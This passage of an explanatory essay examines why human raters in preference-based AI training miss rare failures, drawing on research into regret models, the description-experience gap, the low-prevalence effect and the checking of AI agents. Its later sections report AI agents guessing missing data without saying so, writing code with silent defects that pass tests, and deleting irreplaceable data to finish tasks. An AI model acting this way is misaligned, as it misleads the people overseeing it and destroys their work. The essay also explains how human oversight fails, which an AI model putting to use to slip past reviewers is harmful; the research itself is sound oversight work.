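Knox and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their example, a safe action always earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points. People who compare outcomes without error rank the prize above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. But the safe action is better on average when the prize is 9, and the risky one is better when it is 11. No number of outcome comparisons can distinguish the two cases, but comparisons by regret can, because they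 are choices between gambles. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had used such choices to measure how much people value things, as well as how they rank them.

Knox and colleagues tested whether people judge clips this way, using workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk who watched a delivery van move around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 before small bonuses and penalties. The workers learned these values and drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured each theory by its average error in predicting the choices, which was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for pure guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in partial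 return, people still tended to prefer the path that left the van better placed. Rewards learned with the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences, although both models did well with plenty of data.

So people do consider more than what happens on screen, at least when they know the map. But the task had no randomness, so the study doesn't show how people treat a small risk of disaster. The researchers also removed the data of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. They reasonably took this as a sign of misunderstanding or inattention, but removing the data also removes some of the mistakes that keep the fitted penalty for a disaster low.

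In a follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people judge. People without special training were again closer to regret than to partial return. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved them measurably towards partial return, while asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect on how closely they followed regret. With only nine people per group, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers also ran a version with some luck, in which tunnels sent the van to a random place on the grid. The decision-making question again made no significant difference, but "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did bring people closer to regret, though it wasn't designed to. The luck in this version affected how far the van was from its goal, and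 people still had no rare catastrophe to weigh.

Researchers who build on these ideas often use simulated raters. The robot-training method of Taranovic and colleagues adopts the view that people judge actions against the best available ones, but it concentrates on labels from software with access to measures such as the true reward or the true expected future, which a person watching a robot doesn't have. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object to regret itself on these grounds, because a rater who doesn't know the best possible behaviour can't say how far an action falls short of it. In their model, raters add up what they see and then estimate how well the policy on screen will do from the last moment onwards. This requires raters to know less, and it explains the brick wall example, since anyone can see what is about to happen to the car.

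A fast corner is harder to judge, because almost the only reason to vote against it is an expected loss of 10 points from a crash that the rater has probably never seen. Taking the corner fast saves the robot 2 points, so a rater who thinks such a corner ends in a crash 1 time in 1,000 will vote against it. If the rater thinks the figure is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only 1 point, and the rater will vote for the fast corner in every clip.

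## Do people underweight rare events they learn about from samples?

Raters rarely know how often fast corners end in a crash, so they have to judge the risk from the driving they have watched. Psychologists have studied choices of this kind since the early 2000s and have found that people who learn about a rare loss by sampling are often less put off by it than people who read the odds. The difference between the two groups' choices is called the *description-experience gap*.

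### Two unlabelled buttons

In the standard experiment, a person sees two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each press shows one outcome, such as a loss of 3 points, drawn at random from the outcomes behind that button. The person can make as many free trial presses as they like before choosing one button for a final draw that counts for money. A second group instead reads a list of the outcomes and their chances.

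In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave such choices to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. For each problem, 25 students sampled and another 25 read the odds. In one problem, the first button always took away 3 points. The second took away 32 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, for a slightly worse average loss of 3.2 points. Among the students who sampled, 72% took the gamble, compared with 36% of those who read the odds.

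When the choice was between a 10% chance of winning 32 points and a sure 3 points, 48% of the readers took the gamble but only 20% of the samplers did. In both problems the samplers chose as if the rare outcome mattered less, so a greater taste for risk doesn't explain their choices. Across the experiment's six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average.

Much of this comes from what the students happened to see. They pressed the two buttons a median of 15 times in total per problem. Of the 25 who sampled the rare loss, 12 saw it less often than its true probability would predict, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the other 13, six (46%) took it. That is not far from the 36% among readers, although the comparison is rough with so few people.

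A fair sample can mislead most of the people who draw one. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each press a button 20 times, with a 10% chance of a particular outcome on each press. The outcome appears twice on average, but about 392 people see it less often and about 323 see it more often. The imbalance is far greater for a rarer event. Of the raters who watch 20 deliveries by the smooth robot, 98% see no crash. Almost all of the others see exactly one, which makes the robot seem to crash fifty times as often as it does.

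### How large is the gap?

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), pooled 80 data sets with more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. By the simpler of their two measures of the gap, samplers were on average 9.7 percentage points more likely than readers to choose as if the rare event had little weight. By the other, samplers' choices agreed 13.4 points less often than readers' with prospect theory, the standard account of choice from stated odds, in which small chances get extra weight.

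These averages combine two kinds of problem with very different results. When people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were gambles, the gap was only about 7.5 points, and on the simpler measure it was close to zero.

People who could sample freely didn't sample much. They made a median of 14 draws when one option was safe and 22 when both were risky. In 36% of trials, the person missed at least one possible outcome, typically the rare one. The frequencies people saw matched the true chances in only 1% of trials.

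Experimenters in this field usually call an outcome rare if its chance is 20% or less. The smooth robot's crash, at 1 in 1,000, is 200 times rarer than that limit. A typical laboratory sample would hardly ever include a loss that rare, so the experiment would mostly show how people choose when they don't know that a loss is possible.

### Small samples, recent outcomes and weights

Missing or under-represented events are the best-supported cause of the gap. The evidence is more mixed for a bias towards recent outcomes and for a difference in how people weigh what they have seen.

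Researchers test for recency by splitting each person's draws into an earlier and a later half and checking which half better predicts the final choice. In the 2004 experiment, the earlier half predicted 59% of choices and the later half 75%. If people mostly go by their latest few draws, a rare event has even less chance of influencing them. But Wulff and colleagues found a recency effect only when people decided when to stop drawing, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. This may be because people stop soon after a striking outcome, which then falls at the end of their sample, although the researchers weren't fully satisfied with this explanation. A rater usually judges whatever clips the software sends, so recency probably matters less for raters than the early experiments suggested.

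The third proposed cause is that people give a rare event too little weight even when it appears in their sample as often as its probability implies. Studies measuring these weights have produced conflicting results. Wulff and colleagues list 32 analyses, of which 12 found that samplers gave rare events too little weight and 14 found that they gave them too much. Most of the others found weights that were roughly right or only mildly too high. The methods varied widely, and two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

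A simpler possibility is that people average the outcomes they have seen and pick the option with the better average, which requires no idea of probability. People chose the option with the better sample average 89% of the time when their sample lacked one of the possible outcomes, and 66% of the time when it included them all. People who read the odds picked the option with the better true average only 55% of the time. By this standard, people who sample reason quite well from the evidence they have, but their samples often lack an important outcome.

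A rater who judged the delivery robots this way would score each robot by its average over the deliveries watched. If raters watch 20 deliveries by each robot, 98% of them see the smooth one average 12 points and the cautious one 10, so they prefer the smooth one. A rater who sees a single crash gets an average of about −489 for the smooth robot and rejects it. If everybody votes, the smooth robot wins by about 98 to 2, even though every rater averaged correctly.

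### Does the gap survive an accurate sample?

Missing events do not seem to explain the whole gap, because some of it remains when people see each outcome about as often as its true chance implies. Several teams have tested this, for example by fixing large samples or by showing outcomes in the right proportions. In the studies of this kind that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, the gap still averaged 14.8 points, with a range of 3.5 to 26.1, though some of the methods only reduced sampling error. Wulff and colleagues also found a gap across 3,681 trials from their own collection in which people had, by luck or design, seen roughly the right frequencies. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, also argue that sampling error does not fully explain the underweighting.

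The opposing view is that the early findings reflected a shortage of evidence rather than a quirk of judgement. In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) tried to separate the possible causes. They had 198 people at the University of Nottingham value gambles presented as virtual decks of coloured cards. One group read the percentages. A second turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on screen while they decided. A third had the same record but didn't know they had seen the whole deck. A fourth knew this but had no record, and a fifth saw only 18 cards. Neighbouring set-ups differed in only one thing, such as the memory aid or the size of the sample.

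The overall gap was 9.35 points, very close to the average in the meta-analysis. Of the causes tested one at a time, only sampling bias had a statistically significant effect, and it came from people who saw the rare event too few times. The other changes all moved choices in the expected direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. With about 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The gap between people who read the percentages and those who saw the whole deck without a record was slightly larger than the average in the literature, but it was not statistically significant either.

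Cubitt and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each outcome. People who had seen the whole deck generally gave rare events too much weight, as the readers did. The table below uses the median weights from a 2020 version of their paper to show the weight on the bad outcome in gambles that nearly always paid £16 and otherwise paid nothing. The bad outcome is the rare one in these gambles, as it is for the delivery robot.

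| How people learned the odds | Weight on a 10% chance of nothing | Weight on a 5% chance | Weight on a 2.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the percentages | 25% | 37% | 16% |
| Saw the whole deck, with a record | 27% | 30% | 10% |
| Same, but didn't know it was the whole deck | 38% | 26% | 15% |
| Saw the whole deck, without a record | 45% | 17% | 11% |
| Saw 18 cards, with too few bad ones | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

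The medians are noisy. Readers gave a 5% chance more weight than a 10% chance, which makes little sense. But only the people in the last row valued the gamble almost as if the £16 were certain. They had seen no bad cards, because even one in a sample of 18 would be 5.6%, more than the true 5%. Everyone who had seen the right number of bad cards gave them plenty of weight.

Ido Erev, who worked on the 2004 experiment, puts more emphasis on behaviour, arguing in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that experience leads most people to act as if they believe "it won't happen to me". In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, only 20% of people preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000 to a sure loss of 5. They read the odds and made one choice, with imaginary money. In a later experiment, people chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in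 20 chance of losing 20. At first about half took the gamble. From the sixth round on, they saw the results of both options after each choice, and within a few rounds 65% were gambling. They had read the exact odds at the start, so not knowing about the possible loss can't explain the change.

Erev attributes this underweighting to people relying on a small part of their experience, even when they have a lot of it. They look for past situations that resemble the present one and choose what worked best then. If they recall only 13 such situations, an event with a 5% chance of occurring is more likely than not to be absent from all of them. At the smooth robot's crash rate, a sample of up to 692 deliveries is more likely than not to contain no crashes. Someone who has watched thousands of deliveries, including several crashes, could still judge the next fast corner from a few dozen similar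 corners that ended well.

The timing of people's reactions supports this explanation over simple forgetting. When a rare, extreme outcome occurs, its influence on choices is weakest about three rounds later and strongest 11 to 16 rounds later. If people just forgot old outcomes, the influence would be strongest immediately and then fade.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. The Nottingham participants studied one deck at a time and then valued it, often with the full record in front of them. Erev's participants made the same choice repeatedly, and the gamble usually paid off. Rating work could resemble either task. Someone who compares two robots from a complete log is in the same position as the Nottingham participants, while someone judging their four-hundredth pair of clips that afternoon is closer to Erev's.

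When a failure is as severe as the smooth robot's crash, whether people underweight rare events also matters less than whether their sample includes one. The smooth robot is the better choice only if the crash gets a weight below about 1 in 5,000. Raters who have seen no crash have none to underweight, and a rater who has seen one in 20 deliveries would have to underweight it by a factor of 250 to prefer the smooth robot. Even a rater with a full record of 1,000 deliveries and one crash would have to underweight it by a factor of five.

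### Rarer and more extreme losses

Recent studies suggest that people give a rare event they have seen, such as a disaster, more weight if it was extreme. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2024) found that people underweighted rare outcomes less when those outcomes were extreme. The researchers reproduced this result with a model in which people draw on small samples of memory but extreme events have extra influence. In a preregistered experiment with 277 people, *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays* (Guo, Simonsen and colleagues, 2025) found that people still gave extreme outcomes extra weight up to seven days after learning about the options. *Extreme Outcomes Accentuate Overweighting of Low Probabilities and Underweighting of High Probabilities* (Elston, Leuthold and colleagues, 2024) likewise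 reports that extreme outcomes make people overweight small chances when they choose from experience.

These results are encouraging only for raters who have seen a crash, because they will probably remember it.

Some researchers have begun to study rarer events. *COPING WITH RARE AND EXTREME EVENTS*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a four-option task for humans and rats in which extreme gains and losses occur less than 2% of the time. In earlier work, rats strongly avoided the options that carried rare, extreme losses. In one human version, people learn only by practice, and in the other they also get a partial description of the outcomes. But 2% is still 20 times the smooth robot's crash rate. The 1 in 1,000 chance that Kahneman and Tversky used matches that rate, but they described it in words, so their result can't show what people do after watching a thousand safe outcomes.

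Vaccination is closer to the robot's case. Hertwig and colleagues describe parents who read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Their doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure. The parents and the doctor may disagree about the vaccine even though both have the facts right. An experienced rater is like the doctor, but usually hasn't read any such figure.

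### From choosing gambles to rating clips

Rating differs from these experiments in several ways that could change the result. The participants decided how long to sample, and they sampled a little more when losses were possible. A rater who feels uneasy about a robot usually can't ask for another 50 deliveries. The developer sets the sample size, which affects the chance that the rater sees a crash.

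The participants also played for their own money, usually small sums, while a rater loses nothing if the robot crashes into somebody later. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Wulff and colleagues found no sign that the gap depended on whether people were paid according to their choices. In one experiment in their review, people who played for ten times the usual stakes took about 33 draws instead of 11, and the gap was still 13 points. A rater with a fixed pair of clips can't look for longer when the stakes are higher. This evidence also doesn't cover people who choose on behalf of strangers.

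The biggest difference is that most raters judge one pair at a time. A rater who watches a single delivery from each robot either sees a crash or doesn't, so there are no frequencies to average or weigh. The reward model combines the judgments across pairs. The description-experience gap can therefore affect a single comparison only through what the rater expects to happen after the clip or on another day. After months of watching clips without a crash, a rater who tries to judge the decision to take a corner fast may well underestimate the risk.

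How the question is asked may matter too. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* notes that people who learn from experience tend to overestimate how often rare events happen, yet usually underweight them when choosing. So a rater asked for the smooth robot's crash rate could overestimate it and still vote for that robot. Part of the overestimate may come from the answer scale. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (2023) explains that careless answers about a very small probability have little room to be too low, so they push the average up. The same article notes that mentioning a rare outcome makes people give it more weight. Raters are reminded of crashes when asked how often the robot crashes, but not when asked which clip is better.

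Some raters are now AI systems, and they too can choose differently when they see past outcomes instead of stated odds. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested language models on choices presented in each of these ways. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose about as rationally from histories of outcomes as from stated odds, but in a wider set of reasoning models, most choices were much less rational with histories. Many models did better with a history of 100 outcomes than with one of 20.

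Most of the experiments that found a large gap offered people a safe option. The gap is weakest when both options are risky, which is the choice developers usually face, since any two real policies can fail. Wulff and colleagues suggest that people then miss or underweight rare events in both options, and the errors may cancel out. They also point out that 40% of the choices between two risky options in their data could not have revealed a gap, compared with 13% of the choices that included a safe option. Two studies supplied more than half of the choices between risky options, so the result depends heavily on the problems those two teams picked.

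The errors should cancel only if the failures on both sides are about equally rare and equally bad. Two of the original problems from 2004 illustrate this. When students chose between a 20% chance of winning 4 and a 25% chance of winning 3, 64% of the readers and 44% of the samplers took the 20% chance, a difference that could be luck. When they chose between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 and a 25% chance of winning 3, 64% of the readers took the 2.5% chance, but only 12% of the samplers did. Both options were risky in each problem, but in the second problem, one win was ten times rarer than the other.

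Policies can differ by as much. Suppose that a new robot earns 11 points for each safe delivery and crashes once in 10,000 deliveries. It averages about 10 points per delivery, while the smooth robot averages 2. A rater who watches 20 deliveries by each robot has a 98% chance of seeing no crash. In that case, the rater will prefer the smooth robot because it looks 1 point better.

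## What do raters see in a short clip, and what do they miss?

A rater may notice that the smooth delivery robot takes corners fast or passes close to people without ever seeing it crash. If raters pick up such signs, even a small sample of uneventful clips gives them some evidence of risk. But the sample provides less evidence than its size suggests if they overlook failures that appear on screen.

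### Ratings of danger on the road

People are fairly good at judging visible danger. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,164 people watched six-second clips of simulated motorway driving and rated how dangerous the worst moment of each clip felt to someone riding in the automated car. The 105 scripted events included a car ahead braking hard and another vehicle merging. Each person rated about 65 clips, for a total of 141,628 ratings.

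The researchers used these ratings to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell during each event. They then trained a neural network to predict this curve from the vehicles' motion alone. For events not used in training, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the curve and a typical error of about half a point on a ten-point scale. Predicted risk rose with speed, closeness to other vehicles, and how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision.

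The 0.81 figure describes the estimated curve, not the raw ratings. The method probably accounts for some of it, because the researchers placed the rises in the curve at the scripted manoeuvres, when the vehicles' motion also changes. They checked the method against a simulator study in which 25 people reported risk continuously with a handset. Across nine events, curves rebuilt from three scores per event had an average correlation of 0.72 with the continuous reports.

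A single score for a clip leaves out how long the danger lasted. In one clip, the car followed another too closely the whole time. In another, the car ahead braked and the danger soon passed. Perceived risk peaked at 5.4 in the first clip and 5.1 in the second, so a rater reporting the worst moment would score them about the same. But average perceived risk was 5.4 in the first and 2.8 in the second. If the chance of a crash in each second were proportional to perceived risk, the first clip would be about twice as dangerous. Raters here were told to report the peak, but He and colleagues cite older research in which people judging an experience afterwards gave too much weight to its striking moments and too little to its length.

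Perceived risk also differs from crash risk. The events were simulations, so the researchers had no crash rates to compare with the ratings. A policy trained to keep such ratings low would leave more space and avoid situations that call for hard braking, which would probably prevent many crashes. But it would not learn to avoid failures that happen without these visible warning signs. For example, a delivery robot whose camera sometimes fails to detect glass doors could drive normally until it hit one.

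### Rare targets are easy to miss

Airport screeners and radiologists search for things that are almost never there. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the *low-prevalence effect*. In the best-known experiment, published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

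Those people were searching still images. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) tested whether the same thing happens with video. They showed licensed drivers 333-millisecond dashboard clips and asked whether each contained a hazard, defined as anything the driver would have to respond to, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. The hazard clips ended just before the driver's first visible reaction, so participants could not use the driver's braking or steering as a cue.

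In the first experiment, 16 drivers did the task on two days. Hazards appeared in 50% of the clips on one day and 4% on the other, and after every answer the screen showed whether it was correct. The drivers missed 18.2% of hazards when they were common and 39.7% when they were rare. Four more experiments, each with new participants, varied the conditions.

| Experiment | Set-up | Misses when hazards were more common | Misses when hazards were rarer |
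|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feedback after every clip | 18.2% (hazards in 50% of clips) | 39.7% (4% of clips) |
| 2 | No feedback after individual clips | 23.6% (50%) | 26.6% (4%) |
| 3 | Feedback only after a missed hazard | 16.1% (50%) | 25.6% (4%) |
| 4 | Full feedback, with a chance to change each answer first | 18.0% (50%) | 34.1% (4%) |
| 5 | Full feedback, with half the participants warned about the effect | 36.6% (10%) | 56.9% (1%) |

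In the fourth experiment, people could correct mistaken key presses, which rules out the explanation that they press the "no hazard" key out of habit. In the fifth, the researchers warned one group that "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it". The warning made no significant difference, but with 16 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The 56.9% figure is also rough, because each person saw only five hazards in the 1% session.

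The drivers did not become worse at telling hazards from ordinary driving. Psychologists separate that ability from a person's willingness to report a hazard by using two numbers. If z converts a percentage into its position on a standard bell curve, then

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

In the first experiment, sensitivity was 2.31 when hazards were common and 2.53 when they were rare, a difference that could be due to chance. The criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, so the drivers needed more evidence before they reported a hazard. Their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%.

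This adjustment is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad. With 20 hazards among 500 clips, a typical driver made about 8 misses and 7 false alarms. At the error rates from the other session, the same clips would have produced about 4 misses and 41 false alarms. The stricter criterion therefore cut the total from about 45 mistakes to 15, but it added about four misses to avoid about 35 false alarms. That does more harm than good if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm, and missing a failure as serious as the smooth robot's crash would be far worse than that.

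### Raters who get no feedback

The effect depended heavily on feedback. When hazards are rare, almost all the feedback people get is that there was nothing to report, so they learn to expect nothing. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the same pattern in recent studies of road hazards, blood cells and face matching, where the effect appeared only when people got feedback. But few studies have tested this directly, and an older comparison of two similar experiments found only that feedback made the effect stronger.

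People who compare clips seldom get feedback of this kind, because usually nobody has recorded a correct answer. So they may suffer less from the low-prevalence effect than airport screeners do. But they may still miss things, as the drivers without feedback missed about a quarter of the hazards whether hazards were common or rare.

Without feedback, people may err in the opposite direction. Levari and colleagues reported in 2018 that people sorting coloured patches into blue and purple began to call ambiguous patches blue as truly blue ones became rare. Kosovicheva and colleagues did not see this shift in their own experiment without feedback. If the shift does occur in preference rating, someone who has watched hundreds of uneventful deliveries might start marking robots down for a slight wobble or an awkward stop. This would help if wobbles came before crashes, but otherwise it could lower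 the cautious robot's ratings as easily as the smooth one's.

The penalty in the fitted reward shrinks quickly as more raters miss a failure. In the earlier example, everyone noticed the crash and 95% voted against it, which gave a penalty of 2.94. Raters who miss the crash think they are watching an ordinary smooth delivery, and 80% of them vote for it. If 7% of raters miss it, the penalty is 2.17, and if 30% miss it, the penalty is 0.97. If 57% miss it, as in the fifth road experiment, the votes split almost evenly and the penalty is 0.09.

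Few raters would overlook a robot smashing into a wall, so these numbers are more relevant to subtle failures, such as brushing against a pedestrian's arm. A two-second clip also gives raters six times as long to look as the drivers had. But the drivers knew they were looking for hazards, while a rater who is asked which clip is better may not be looking for any.

### Attempts to reduce the misses

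Researchers have had little success in getting people to search more carefully. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several measures that failed to remove the effect, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. The cause of the misses is also still in dispute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter shifts might help more than new instructions.

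The most successful approach is to make targets less rare by planting some. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in an earlier study, and only one worked: inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the real displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback improved detection in the real displays, whether the extra displays came in one block, with a T in half of them, or were scattered through the session, with a T in every one. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

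People improved mainly at finding targets that resembled the planted ones. In a second experiment, they looked for both T and O, and they got better at finding each letter in proportion to how often the planted displays contained it. Further tests suggested that the plants worked by making the planted target seem more common, and that the feedback mattered less. If a developer plants clips of robots hitting walls, raters should therefore get better at spotting those collisions, but they may not get better at spotting a kind of failure the developer hasn't thought of.

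*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting test cases in cancer screening did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Incentives may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, although a target's frequency had more influence than its reward.

Becker and colleagues describe a study in which the effect disappeared when people were asked to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. Everybody had to pick something, so there was no threshold to set too high. But this meant that people picked an item even when the display had no target. The effect came back when other researchers added a second step, in which people said whether the item they had picked really was a target.

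Comparing two clips already forces this kind of choice, so asking "Which of these looks more dangerous?" might avoid the problem of a strict threshold. None of these studies tested that question on pairs of clips, though. Asking which clip is better doesn't isolate danger, because the rater can answer based on speed or smoothness alone.

### An experiment on labels for training AI

Companies that train AI systems to detect fraud or disease need people to label examples, most of which are negative. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied whether the low-prevalence effect biases the labels and then the systems trained on them. Participants had to decide whether a picture of a white blood cell showed a blast, a type of cell treated as cancerous in this task.

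They first reanalysed earlier experiments with students, who got no feedback during the main task but knew what share of the cells were blasts. The students still missed a larger share of the blasts as blasts became rarer. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them. So the effect can occur without feedback during the task, and being told the exact proportion may be enough to produce it.

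A majority vote among seven students slightly increased the misses at 10%. This happens whenever the typical person misses more than half of the targets. If three raters each miss 57% of failures independently, a majority of them misses 60%. All three miss the same failure only 18% of the time, so a developer who investigates every clip that any rater flags would catch far more failures, but would also get more false alarms. Raters who share the same bias tend to miss the same failures, so the real benefit is smaller.

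The team then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Of the unlabelled images, 20% showed blasts. A third of the images users saw came from a separate set with known answers, and users got feedback only on those. The researchers set the share of blasts among the feedback images to either 20% or 50%, and asked users for either a yes-or-no answer or a probability on a slider.

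When blasts made up 20% of the feedback and people answered yes or no, individuals missed between 35% and 40% of blasts. Combining the votes of nine people into one label lowered the miss rate to 28%. Raising the share of blasts in the feedback to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, even though the images to be labelled stayed the same. Asking for probabilities also reduced misses in the combined labels.

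The best labels in the 20% condition came from correcting the probabilities afterwards. If p is the original probability and f the corrected one, the formula is

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The researchers chose α and β to make the corrected values fit the images with known answers as closely as possible. A positive β moves every estimate towards "blast", and α makes the estimates more or less extreme. They applied the correction first to each person's answers and then to the average of nine people. The final labels missed about 9% of blasts, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The second correction was needed because individuals still missed almost 60% of blasts after the first.

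Averages below 50% were still quite informative. After the individual corrections, about three quarters of the images with an average between roughly 29% and 43% showed blasts, but rounding those averages to yes or no would have labelled them all negative. A vote between two clips similarly loses information, because it doesn't record a rater's slight unease about the smooth robot.

Neural networks trained on the labels had mostly the same faults as the labels. Networks trained on the yes-or-no labels from the 20% condition missed 24% of blasts in new images, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. Networks trained on the corrected probabilities missed the fewest in that condition.

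These results are promising for failures that developers already know about, but 20% is far above the smooth robot's crash rate. The correction also needs examples with known answers, so nobody can fit α and β for a kind of failure that has never been recorded. In the original collection of feedback images, half of those examples were blasts.

### Checking the work of AI agents

People who check software agents often have far more information than a short clip provides. They can read what the agent did, inspect the result and test it, but they still miss a lot, even when failures are common.

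In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the automatic tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They left 43 unfixed, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

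In 65 of the 71 cases, they made checks beyond the required tests. Often these were too general to help, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases their checks produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would have looked careful but missed the defect, while one with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

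The results varied widely with the defect and the person. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. People also improved from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions did. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the kind of feedback may matter too. The drivers' feedback mostly confirmed that there was no hazard, while many of these programmers learned that they had approved faulty code.

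A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If alertness does fade this fast, it will not last between the smooth robot's crashes, which are on average a thousand deliveries apart.

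Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check agents that use a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. In one task from the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The final answer was wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six of them the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it guessed, and only three of the six participants noticed.

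The second study compared three ways of summarising what an agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. An overview of sensible steps can hide a mistake in carrying out one of them, and the smooth robot's driving may reassure raters in much the same way.

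For the third study, the team built the checklist into a new interface, with links to the evidence for each item. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73% using the old interface, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. They found errors in 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. A developer who treated confidence as a sign of accuracy would therefore trust these wrong judgements more with the new interface than with the old one.

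Even people who examine every step can overlook harm if they are judging something else. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues collected 2,518 runs by AI agents on software, computer-use and science tasks. The software and computer-use runs had labels marking each step correct or incorrect. A step counted as incorrect if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led the agent away from solving the task. In a separate safety audit, an AI judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, mostly destructive operations on files and databases. The step labels marked 54% of these actions correct.

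The annotators were not necessarily careless, since deleting somebody's data to free up disk space can be an effective way to complete a task. In one run, an agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free up space, and the run still counted as solved. The audit's results are uncertain because two AI judges disagreed about how common unsafe actions were. By their counts, between 3 and 14 of the runs that passed included an irreversible, destructive action.

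AI raters also had trouble finding where runs went wrong. Rahman and colleagues asked six AI models, all of which now have successors, to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best picked the right step in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the computer-use runs. A small model trained for the task did better, so models can learn this skill.

A clip's position in the run also affects what raters see. In about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. A rater who watched only the end of such a run would usually see the agent finish its work normally and miss the mistake many steps earlier.

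## Do raters count a lucky escape as a success?

A rater can notice everything in a clip and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the smooth delivery robot squeezes between a pedestrian and a wall. The pedestrian happens to step back in time, nobody gets hurt, and the parcel arrives early. This is a *near miss*, an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. A rater might see it as a narrow escape or as a quick, successful delivery.

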